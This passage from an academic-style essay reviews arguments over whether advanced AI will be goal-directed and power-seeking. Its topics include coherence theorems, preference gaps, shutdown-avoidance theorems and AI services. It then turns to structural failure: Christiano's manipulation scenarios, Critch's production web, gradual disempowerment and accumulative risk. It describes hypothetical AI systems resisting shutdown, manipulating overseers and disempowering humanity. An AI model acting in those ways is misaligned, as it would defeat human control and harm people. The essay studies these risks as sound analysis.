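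Grace answered that an observer's ability to rationalize a machine's behaviour doesn't make the machine's actual preferences consistent. In the exchange that followed, she and Shah found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Shah told her that the argument for coherence "goes through fine" if an agent already cares about fairly simple things. He rejected an argument he used to hear often, which assumes only that an AI is superintelligent, infers that it must be rational and therefore maximize expected utility, and concludes that everyone ends up dead. He thought it questionable whether GPT-3, the language model of the time, cared about anything.

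Grace and Shah settled on a distinction between weakly having goals, or having some drive toward something at least some of the time, and strongly having them, or pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence arguments give a system with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones, but they don't show that an intelligent system has weak goals to begin with. Grace pictured a force that pulls systems toward being more goal-directed, probably vanishes where there are no goals, and has an unknown strength everywhere else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, where she wrote up the position, accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour, and Shah approved her summary.

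The AI researcher Richard Ngo was less satisfied. Grace's reply depends on preferences that exist inside a system and differ from its behaviour, but in a footnote she explains them as a tendency to produce some outcomes rather than others in a range of circumstances, which is again behaviour. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take enough damage, but nobody knows what it would mean for a real person to have 40 health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, replied that a theory of health points would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said he would worry about a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible.

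Ngo's criticism is fair, and it is a strong objection to inferring a future AI's inner design from a theorem. It is a weaker objection to the modest prediction that a system which keeps undoing its own work will either change or lose out to one that doesn't, because we can recognize that kind of waste without a definition of preference.

The objectors also have an answer that doesn't rely on inner preferences. Almost any training process that scores a system on later results will give a low score to one that runs in circles. Some utility function assigns a high value to running in circles, but the training doesn't reward that function. This is a good argument, but it relies on a claim about how people train AI, not on the theorem. The full case must then show both that the system will care about outcomes and that a competent system that cares about outcomes will be dangerous. Shah agrees.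 He thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents, but not because of the theorem.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Shah uses the construction to argue that even if capable agents will maximize expected utility, this tells us little. The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects that premise. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that an agent can avoid every sure loss without maximizing expected utility, and that the theorems researchers have cited to the contrary don't exist.

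Thornley's argument concerns completeness, the assumption that an agent given any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, and still prefer neither after a dollar is added to the egg. He calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so no utility function can represent its choices.

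A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg. The trader offers the album for it, and since the agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, it may accept. The trader then offers the egg back for the album plus a dollar. The agent doesn't prefer keeping the album to making this trade either, so it may accept again, leaving it with the original egg and a dollar less.

But the agent's preferences don't require it to accept both offers. Thornley proposes a policy that always avoids the loss, which is never to choose an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has traded the egg for the album refuses to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. Refusing doesn't leave the agent worse off by its own preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

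Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the most thorough defence of the money-pump approach, requires such an argument to show that an otherwise rational agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Thornley's agent may end up paying but doesn't have to, and his policy removes the risk. Gustafsson's arguments for the theorem's other three assumptions all take completeness for granted, so if the argument for completeness fails, they don't apply to agents with gaps.

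Thornley's proof that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences requires the agent to have transitive strict preferences, know which offers are coming, and be able to predict its later choices and take them into account now. He argues that if an agent loses money because it couldn't foresee an offer, the loss may reflect its foresight more than its preferences.

The policy also makes an agent's choices depend on its past. Suppose two agents hold the album, and a trader offers each the egg minus a dollar. The one that inherited the album may accept, while the one that gave up the egg for it has to refuse. This is odd but not obviously irrational, and a machine with a memory could easily follow the policy.

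One reply combines the money pump with the complete class theorem in an attempt to rebuild the missing theorem. According to the complete class theorem, a policy must maximize expected utility for some set of probabilities, or else another policy dominates it, doing better in some circumstances and worse in none. Thornley answered that this theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, and that the money pump rules out only cyclic preferences. The egg's owner has no cycle, since its one strict preference is for the egg over the egg minus a dollar. But its preferences don't fit any ranking of the three options, because the album would have to tie with both versions of the egg, which don't tie with each other.

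Thornley's condition about transitivity can also be challenged. Suppose a coin flip puts the egg in one of two closed boxes and the album in the other, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box looks better, since each box is equally likely to hold either treasure and the left one also holds a dollar. But whichever way the coin landed, the agent doesn't prefer the contents of the left box to those of the right, because an extra dollar isn't enough to make it prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg. On the principle that one shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse, the agent shouldn't disprefer the right box. Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that satisfies this principle will violate transitivity, which allows money pumps. Thornley's agent can still avoid this by giving up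 the principle, so the result makes incomplete preferences more awkward but doesn't rule them out.

The most interesting reply is that an agent with gaps has a reason to fill them. Think of such an agent as a committee of two, Ann and Bob, which acts only if both agree. Tomorrow it will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. The first is worth 3 to Ann and costs Bob 1, and the second is worth 3 to Bob and costs Ann 1. If they wait until tomorrow, one of them will veto whichever offer arrives, and both will get nothing. If they agree today to accept either offer, each can expect

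½ · 3 − ½ · 1 = 1

Both therefore want the agreement. Once they make it, the committee accepts and refuses these offers just as a single agent maximizing the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities would. Thornley's policy doesn't help here, because it protects an agent from giving up what it had, and the committee's problem is missed gains.

This reply also depends on assumptions. The committee must be uncertain about what is coming, and it must be able to bind itself, because one member will later regret agreeing. Ann and Bob must also already be expected-utility maximizers. Where these conditions hold, an agent will tend to close the gaps that harm it most, and it may never close the rest.

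Some readers also challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful AI with incomplete preferences that wouldn't simply be a bad design. The request is reasonable, but the coherence argument was supposed to show that no such system could exist, and the lack of an example doesn't show that. People may be a similar case. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* suggests that evolution gave humans and other mammals many values, such as friendship, fear and play, which remain malleable. Avoiding strictly dominated strategies then helps determine what someone does with these values, without replacing them with a fixed ranking.

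Incomplete preferences don't guarantee safety. An AI might have a gap in its preferences between a world full of paperclips and a world full of staples, yet strongly prefer both to a world where people have switched it off. So Thornley's argument refutes the claim that every capable agent must maximize expected utility, but leaves open whether agents with incomplete preferences are dangerous. The argument may do more to help designers than to weaken the objection. If preference gaps can survive in a capable system, someone could try to build one with a gap between staying on and shutting down. That system would have no reason to give anything up to stay on.

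### Long tasks without goals of their own

Soares bases his argument for expecting goal-directed systems on what long tasks require, so the points about utility functions don't apply to it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano criticized the argument on other grounds in the discussion under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*.

Suppose a system is very good at telling people which action would produce the most X. Christiano says we should test whether it wants X by asking it which action would produce the most Y. If it answers just as well, it has shown that it can work out the consequences of actions, but not that it wants X. A language model that can suggest a way around each obstacle, and is connected to tools that carry out its suggestions, can complete a long task in this way. It then wants the outcome by Soares's definition, but its user can change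 what it wants by typing a different instruction.

Christiano thought the argument switched between two meanings of "want". Arguments for catastrophe depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants or to test for it. A system that pursues whatever users prompt it to pursue doesn't fit that description, and its persistence doesn't imply that it will undermine its overseers' tests. He also thought Soares had misunderstood the people who asked when the pessimists would change their minds. They meant that models didn't seem to have preferences about their own training, or preferences that stayed the same over time. They already knew that a user could prompt a model to pursue an outcome.

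Soares had pointed out that nobody can plan a long task completely in advance, so someone has to keep running such a system as events unfold. Christiano's side accepted this and asked why one couldn't do that by asking the system at each point for a good next action. Another researcher in the discussion described how one might train it for a six-month project. A person reviews the AI's work an hour at a time and rates each hour by how useful it seems for the project. An AI trained this way may learn to take steps that a reviewer will think useful, without ever wanting the project to succeed. Companies seem to work similarly, since employees do what their managers ask and leave the long-term aims to them.

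If reviewers can't see that a strange step is brilliant, they will mark it down, and the AI will perform worse than one rewarded for the final result. Nobody in the exchange showed how large this gap in performance would be. For Soares's argument to be the near-tautology he claims, the gap would have to be enormous for every possible method of this kind.

Kokotajlo defended Soares by separating the question of whether AI systems want things from the question of whether people can see and control what they want. An AI that wants whatever its prompt asks for would be very safe, he said, but it still wants something. Soares's title is about wanting, and "hidden uncontrollable wanting" is a separate issue. He proposed first agreeing that long tasks go with wanting, and then arguing about visibility and control. He was fairly hopeful about the second question if AI systems keep reasoning in words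 that people can read and those words continue to reflect what the systems are doing. His research at the time was about what happens when they don't.

Christiano replied that, on this interpretation, he saw no reason for anyone to read Soares's essay. He thought it would be simpler to point out that language models already act as agents when someone sets them up to, that companies will deploy more of them, and that competent agents would be frightening if their goals conflicted with human interests. Kokotajlo said that was almost exactly what he usually told people.

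So Kokotajlo's defence succeeds by weakening the conclusion. Premise 1 gives us systems that steer toward outcomes, but premise 2 needs systems that steer toward outcomes nobody chose. Christiano thinks such systems could arise, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward in many settings is likely to want reward, or something that consistently accompanies it, and he expects this tendency to grow with overall competence and depend little on the length of the tasks. If so, every new model provides some evidence of this tendency or its absence, and the mildness of past models should have reassured the pessimists at least a little.

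The discussion took place when language models got most of their abilities from imitating human text. The researcher who proposed the hourly reviews conceded that the reassurance would weaken if agents got most of their ability from large amounts of reinforcement learning. Developers have since moved in that direction by training models on tasks whose results a program can check. This brings the models closer to the case that worries Christiano, though it doesn't show what goals they have learned.

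A later review of Soares's essay lists ways an AI could be good at long tasks without being a disaster. It might want both to finish the job and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Or its desire might take a form that never makes betraying its overseers look attractive. The reviewer thinks both are possible in principle but difficult in practice, and adds that people could also decline to build such systems and keep humans involved, despite the economic pressure.

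### From keeping options open to catastrophe

The idea that a desire for integrity could outweigh a desire for results is also central to the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking theorems. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

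Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, uses the example to separate three increasingly strong claims. The first is that power would help to realize a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power. The third, which arguments for catastrophe need, is that these agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks the theorems support only claims weaker than the third, and that the papers presenting them rely on conjecture to reach it.

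Thorstad criticizes a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. It divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximize their total value to it. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip the region of resources whenever it can use them elsewhere. If it does care, but the region's best and worst states differ in value by at most 10, it will still take the resources if they are worth more than 10 elsewhere. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare.

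Thorstad then looks at Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe, in which each region consists of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1, which ruins it, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more heavily than others. Thorstad observes that the model leaves these weights to be set from outside, presumably by the agent's designers. They could give a large weight to the region where humans live, and resources would then flow toward humanity.

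The objectors have a good reply here. An agent that gives the human region a large weight will fill it with 1s, and will still scramble some of its bits to get the resources to do so. It cares a great deal about the region but not at all about what the people there want done with it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the agent won't leave the humans alone, whatever its values are. A larger weight doesn't solve the problem unless the agent also values the right things. But Thorstad is right that their theorems don't show how hard it would be to give an agent the right values, and the two offer little argument elsewhere that it would be hard.

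He mainly criticizes the work of Turner and colleagues, whose theorems show that for most ways of shuffling the rewards, the best policy keeps options open and avoids shutdown. He asks what "most" could mean for the behaviour of an actual machine. A machine acts on the reward it has learned, or on its beliefs about the reward, regardless of what it would do if the rewards were shuffled. "Most" therefore has to refer to the different ways designers or environments could have shaped the machine, and we can use it to predict the machine's behaviour only if they are likely to shape it badly.

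To show how little the counting establishes, Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of ranking these acts put something other than helping first, but nobody would conclude that a moderately decent person is likely to harm her. The objectors will say that we already know where decent people get their values, and that nobody knows how to make sure an AI has them. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue this, but he replies that the argument then rests on the difficulty of training good values and the theorem adds very little to it.

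He also turns the counting argument around by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a group of many states that an agent can move between freely but can never leave. All the agent does there is something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the toy case, with three other final states, staying on was best in 3 of 4 draws. If Dreamland has nine states, each with its own random value, then going there is best in 9 of 12. By the reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would then go to Dreamland and stay there for ever.

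If the objectors accept this, Thorstad says, they have an easy solution to the shutdown problem. If they say that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, they are no longer counting states but discussing what the agent cares about. The second answer is surely right, because an agent that wants something in the outside world gets about as little of it in Dreamland as when it is off. But this also suggests that the objectors can drop the count and argue directly that an agent with goals in the outside world will usually have more influence over that world if it stays on, which is close to Tarsney's approach.

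Even if an agent would avoid being shut down, it doesn't follow that it would disempower humanity. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if we assume almost nothing about an agent's design, it may tend to preserve its options. But Gallow doubts that removing human influence would preserve them, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with and so might close off some possibilities. Thorstad also suggests simple precautions, such as having an AI estimate how likely people are to judge an act non-catastrophic and ignore every act that falls below some threshold. A strong optimizer could make such a filter less reliable by searching many plans. If the estimate lets through one catastrophic plan in a thousand, an agent that considers a million catastrophic plans will find a thousand that pass. However, this objection depends on how accurate the estimate is, which the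 theorems don't cover.

Thorstad's criticism succeeds against anyone who cites the theorems as proof that AI will seek catastrophic power. It is weaker against Tarsney, who argues only that the temptation is strong when nearly absolute power is within reach. A decent agent could resist that temptation, as most people resist robbing banks. Whether developers can reliably produce decent agents depends on training, so theorems about optimal policies can't settle it.

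### Services instead of an agent

The critics discussed so far assume that a single system does the work, and ask what goals it would have. Eric Drexler, who set out his model of comprehensive AI services in 2019, questions whether the work needs a single system.

Suppose a city wants a bridge. One service surveys the river, several others propose designs, and another looks for ways each design might collapse. The city council picks a design, and more services order the steel and schedule the work. When the surveyors find soft ground under the east bank, the council sends the designs back. The bridge gets built despite many surprises. Soares says this requires something that keeps steering toward its target, but here the council and the services do the steering together. Each service stops when its job is done and has no use for power over the city.

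Drexler argues that a group of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent, which Grace mentions as related to Shah's argument. This applies to the objection that the arrangement is itself an agent and will become coherent under pressure. Suppose three services vote on designs A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the group's are cyclic, so a trader could exploit them to take the group's money.

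The objectors can answer that processes, like single machines, face pressure to become coherent. For example, a city that keeps redesigning its bridge will waste a lot of money and eventually appoint a chief engineer. This is probably true, and companies do tend to put someone in charge. But people within a process that becomes more coherent in this way can still change its aim. The council can cancel the bridge, and no AI service will try to stop it, provided that the services are as limited as Drexler describes.

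The economic objection is harder to answer. Gwern's argument that people slow machines down applies to every point at which services wait for a decision. Also, if people carry out a plan they don't understand, the system that wrote it is in effect acting through them. If they understand and approve the plan, they might as well let the system carry it out, which is quicker. Either way, the buyer of a service seems to gain little from keeping the steps apart.

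Drexler's model can accommodate some of this. A service can run at full speed within its own task, and carry out an approved plan, without acquiring aims beyond the job. The speed argument supports removing people from particular steps, but not yet merging all the steps into one system with a single lasting goal. But a buyer who wants a whole business run for years without having to make decisions is asking for something close to that. Anyone who trains an agent to pursue open-ended success may gain a large advantage over more careful competitors. Even if nearly everybody uses bounded services, a single developer could still build such an agent, and the services would then matter mainly as a defence against it.

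### What remains of premise 1

Premise 1 is not a logical necessity. Shah's construction shows that maximizing expected utility is compatible with any behaviour, and Thornley's policy shows that an agent can avoid sure losses without maximizing expected utility.

Read as a claim about a tendency, the premise applies to systems that already have goals of some kind and lose something by pursuing them inconsistently. If the system or its makers can notice and correct the loss, they have a reason to do so. Nobody has established how strong this tendency is, and it may stop long before a system comes close to maximizing expected utility. Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" hypothesis is that greater intelligence goes with less coherence, which would mean that other forces outweigh the tendency toward coherence.

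The premise is easiest to defend as a claim about what developers choose to build. The companies' aims are a good reason to expect goal-directed systems, but a weaker reason to expect fully coherent agents. On this reading, the outcome depends on decisions that people could make differently.

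## The reply that agent-centred work neglects structural failure

Several researchers argue that even if developers build no coherent agents, or build only ones that do what their owners ask, people could still lose control of the world, and perhaps die out, because of the way many AI systems, companies and governments interact. If these researchers are right, people who study only misaligned agents are overlooking a catastrophe about as bad as the one that worries the objectors most.

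### Getting what can be measured

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways to persuade him and keep the ones that work, but trial and error can't be used in this way to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, uses this example to explain how AI could make the world worse while appearing to improve it. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so it will help people reach goals they can measure much more than goals they can't. It will do more to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and more to raise people's wealth on paper than to give them real control over resources.

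A wider search makes the problem worse. Suppose a police force picks whichever method most reduces reported crime. If it considers ten methods, the best may be better street lighting, which cuts both reported and actual crime by 5%. If it considers ten million, some will probably cut reports by half by making people afraid to report anything, and the force will pick one of those.

In Christiano's scenario, people notice such failures for a while and choose better measures. But as the world grows more complicated, this becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people give the task to systems that also learn by trial and error and pursue something easy to measure. Companies make profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors try to use their wealth to affect the world, but their advisers only manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Human intentions gradually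 stop having much effect on where society goes, and large attempts at reform fail because millions of optimizing systems work against them.

Christiano calls this kind of failure "going out with a whimper", and no single system plans it. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely risk scenarios involve a world where very few humans understand the most important domains.

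However, the scenario supports the reply less than it seems to. It doesn't depend on a single agent, but it involves many systems that optimize. Christiano also presents it as what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. An AI that hides crimes from the police chief isn't doing what the chief wanted. The scenario therefore shows that millions of slightly misaligned systems could cause the harm the objectors fear from one, but not that aligned systems could.

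### A process that doesn't depend on who carries it out

When a group of friends is walking to a restaurant and one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Different people take the lead at different times. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on which participant does what. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping one friend away from the restaurant.

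Critch thinks competition between companies is a process of this kind, and he tells a story about where it could lead. Several technology companies start selling software that analyses a firm's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their job, including settling conflicts between employees. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

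The most automated firms also make deals fastest, and they begin to trade with one another. Firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities trade with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls the production web, which can run without input from companies outside it. One firm in the web then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, robots and software replace all the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

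At this point most people are better off, because the web sells them many goods very cheaply. But human-run banks are too slow for the web, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to follow what is happening. The courts can do little, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web's facilities, which are also well defended. The firms no longer need to keep anyone happy, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive and machines don't.

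Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the web's companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. All these versions end the same way, because the pressure to produce more continues by another route whenever someone blocks one.

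The process can also be fast. For example, two countries each build a system that detects attacks and automatically annihilates the attacker, hoping to deter the other. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but the policy of deterring threats with threats is also a cause. Putting people in charge of the launch may not help much if they have orders to retaliate and the detector gives a false alarm.

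One reader, who had everyone they mentored study Critch's essay, doubted its assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automated ones. If firms that keep people in charge lose business slowly, there is more time to change the rules.

The story also leaves it unclear whether each company's AI is aligned with its owners. Critch describes the firms' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned early in the boom. A company that uses up its shareholders' oxygen has clearly not served them, so an objector can blame the ending on ordinary misalignment. A second reader concluded roughly this, writing that the biggest problems do concern agency and that the essay distracts from them.

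### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the argument that depends much less on misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. They answer that this is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because the systems have always needed people to function. They think the second reason is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

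In the American economy, pay for work makes up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70%. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms have a reason to produce those things. If AI does most of the work, this money stops going mainly to workers. Strikes also lose their force, because employers no longer need the people who are striking. Firms that insist on human oversight lose to competitors that don't. Even the expectation of automation speeds up the change, because workers stop learning skills that AI will soon have and employers stop teaching them, which makes the AI more necessary when it arrives.

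This could make people richer while reducing their influence over the economy. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the human share of it falls from 100% to 5%. People would have five times as much as before but direct only a twentieth of the world's production. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It can become absolute when people need something that growth doesn't make more plentiful. If they hold 5% of the money and have to bid for land against AI-run companies that want it just as much, they will get about 5% of it. Energy and raw materials could become unaffordable in the same way, while the usual statistics still showed a healthy economy.

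The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and eventually consume much of the world's culture, a harmful idea could survive without human followers. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting then brought out similar behaviour in another company's model.

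States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped persuade rulers to build schools and extend political rights. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies could become less responsive for the same reason. It would also need fewer human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. With better surveillance, it might stop protests before they began.

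These systems may not keep each other in check, because protecting people from one can leave them more exposed to another. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living just when the state had stopped depending on them for its revenue. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. Similarly, a state that regulates AI-generated culture to protect people gains power over how they understand the world, and could use that power to avoid criticism.

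The history shows that rulers often have selfish reasons to look after people, but not that these are the only reasons. Retired people do little paid work and still have a lot of political influence in democracies. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still need workers, and that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. But the second answer suggests that good institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them. It is unclear how long they could do so if almost nobody's work were needed.

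People who worry about structural failure disagree on how likely it is. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial. They also quote a much bolder personal estimate from Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

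In the accumulative case, the trigger may be small. Suppose a society can survive any shock below 10 on some scale. Each year, AI-related disruptions lower this limit by 2 and repairs raise it by 1. A shock of 4 would do no lasting harm in the first year, but after seven years the limit is 3 and the same shock is fatal. Someone who studied only the shock would miss most of the reason the society collapsed. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

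Her main example is set in 2040. Fake evidence has become so common and convincing that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices such as refrigerators and use them to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Any one of these problems might be manageable alone, but each makes the others harder to manage. For instance, a government that nobody trusts will struggle to respond to a blackout.

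This scenario differs from gradual disempowerment in two ways. It ends in collapse, whereas the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen during an economic boom. It also includes criminals, bioterrorists and oppressive governments who intend harm. None of them aims at the collapse of civilization, so the collapse is a structural failure even though some of its causes are deliberate.

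Kasirzadeh also suggests a possible reason why research on existential risk has paid little attention to such scenarios. Debates about decisive risks have historically focused on reinforcement learning and models of an agent in an environment, while research on the social harms of AI has covered many other kinds of system. This fits Flint's worry that researchers who use one model for everything will mistake its features for features of the world.

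### When every part does what its owner asked

Suppose three AI systems are each fully aligned with the organization that owns them. The first runs deliveries for a shipping company and replaces the drivers to cut costs. The second works for the tax office and shifts taxation from wages to the profits of automated companies, because wages are shrinking. The third writes very persuasive political advertisements for the shipping company. Each does its job honestly and would stop if its owner told it to. But the drivers have lost their income, their importance as taxpayers and some of their influence on elections. An engineer who searched all three systems for hidden goals would find nothing wrong.

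An analysis confined to one agent misses this because it treats everything outside the agent as the environment. The delivery system's environment includes the tax office, voters and other shipping companies, which all change in response to systems like it. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system meets its local specification.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. It traces a path from widespread use of AI, through the loss of paid work, to people who can't afford basic needs. Much of the risk management on this path has to come late, through decisions about how society adopts AI and provides for people without work.

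Agent models are still useful here, since game theorists routinely study many agents at once. Critch says his story has two explanations, which are as compatible as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. One is that many agents each contributed to the disaster, so a remedy would be to give every AI a strong preference against human marginalization and extinction. The other is that competitive pressure gradually excluded people, so a remedy would be to reduce that pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

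However, the case creates a problem for premise 2, that coherent agents with the wrong goals cause the most catastrophic outcomes. Permanent disempowerment that ends in extinction is just as bad if nobody intended it. The objectors can still give priority to agents, but they have to show that structural failure is easier to prevent, less likely, or another way of producing the same agents.

### Could aligned AI warn people in time?

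The objectors can argue that structural failure would be much easier to prevent if alignment had succeeded. If a company's AI saw that its business would leave its shareholders without oxygen, and it really wanted to help them, it would tell them. An AI that kept the board happy while drifting from what the board wanted would be misaligned in the ordinary sense. Governments, whose leaders also want to live, would have capable advisers too, and a fairly small number of governments have authority over most of the companies that matter.

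This is a good reply to the production web as Critch tells it, since that story relies on people realizing very late what is happening. But an honest warning doesn't always change which choice is rational. Suppose two companies can each keep people in charge of important decisions or hand those decisions to AI. If both keep people in charge, each gets 3. If both hand over, each gets 1. If only one hands over, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Handing over is better for each company whatever the other does, so an aligned adviser might truthfully recommend it to both, and they would each end up with 1 instead of 3.

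The advisers would also point out that an enforceable agreement would make both companies better off. The advisers could help draft it and detect cheating. Kulveit and colleagues agree that AI could help, and recommend AI delegates that represent people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining. The disagreement is about whether such help would be enough. It would probably work best if a few governments had to agree, and less well if thousands of companies could each gain by moving to a country that hadn't signed.

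Much also depends on what it costs to look after people. Suppose most companies reinvest everything they earn, while some reinvest 95% and spend the rest on people, and all get the same returns. By the time the first group has grown 10,000-fold, the second will have grown about 6,300-fold. With a gap that small, competition would take a very long time to push out the companies that spend on people. Supervision could be a much larger disadvantage because, as Gwern argues, people who check a fast machine's decisions slow it down a great deal. If people can trust an AI to act for them without checking each step, they can avoid most of this delay. Alignment research on single systems would then also do a lot to prevent structural failure.

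But an AI aligned with its owner is not necessarily aligned with anyone else. If a government no longer needs its citizens' work, taxes or military service, its AI adviser may correctly tell the ruler that he can safely ignore them. The ruler is still in control and sees no failure to correct, but most people have lost their influence. Better alignment between the ruler and his AI would make this worse.

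### Would slow failures leave time for correction?

A successful coup by a superintelligent agent would leave no second chance. But if people lose influence over decades, they can protest, change the law or stop buying from automated companies.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that reduces them, and so depict societies that slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Ishizaki and Sugiyama go further in a 2025 formal model, in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity. They assume that nothing from outside disrupts the process except limited resources. Jedlička considers this highly unlikely in the real world.

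The criticism draws on the sociology of expectations. A false belief can ruin a sound bank by causing a run, and people may likewise respond to what they expect from AI long before the technology can do it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that could be caused by the expectation that very advanced AI is approaching. This possibility makes a smooth decline less likely, but the future still isn't safe, because the break could involve serious conflict.

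The charge that these scenarios leave out opposition is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, protests and regulation and give reasons why each could lose its force. But Jedlička is right to demand more on this point, because those reasons aren't evidence that any of these checks will fail, and the paper doesn't show that all of them would fail together.

The main difficulty for the objectors' reply is that people may not recognize the problem until late. Christiano expects that there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a while. Some countries may "really put on the brakes", he writes, but they will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Suh, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then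 collapse before automation is complete. Workers who judged the change by their pay would welcome it at first and have little warning of the collapse.

People must also still be able to act once they recognize the problem. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people will eventually be unable to undo such changes. He expected that they will have no alternative to the system they depend on, and that the system will be powerful enough to stop them. He also said that almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, most of them machines, won't want to go back.

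So the length of the process matters less than the time between broad agreement that something is wrong and the loss of the power to fix it. If a decline lasts thirty years but agreement takes longer, people have no chance to stop it. Some structural failures, such as Critch's automated war, would be over within hours. Still, a slow failure offers many opportunities for partial correction, such as a tax, a strike or a new law, while a surprise takeover offers almost none. Anyone who reasons from the worst case can reasonably treat this as a reason to consider a takeover worse.

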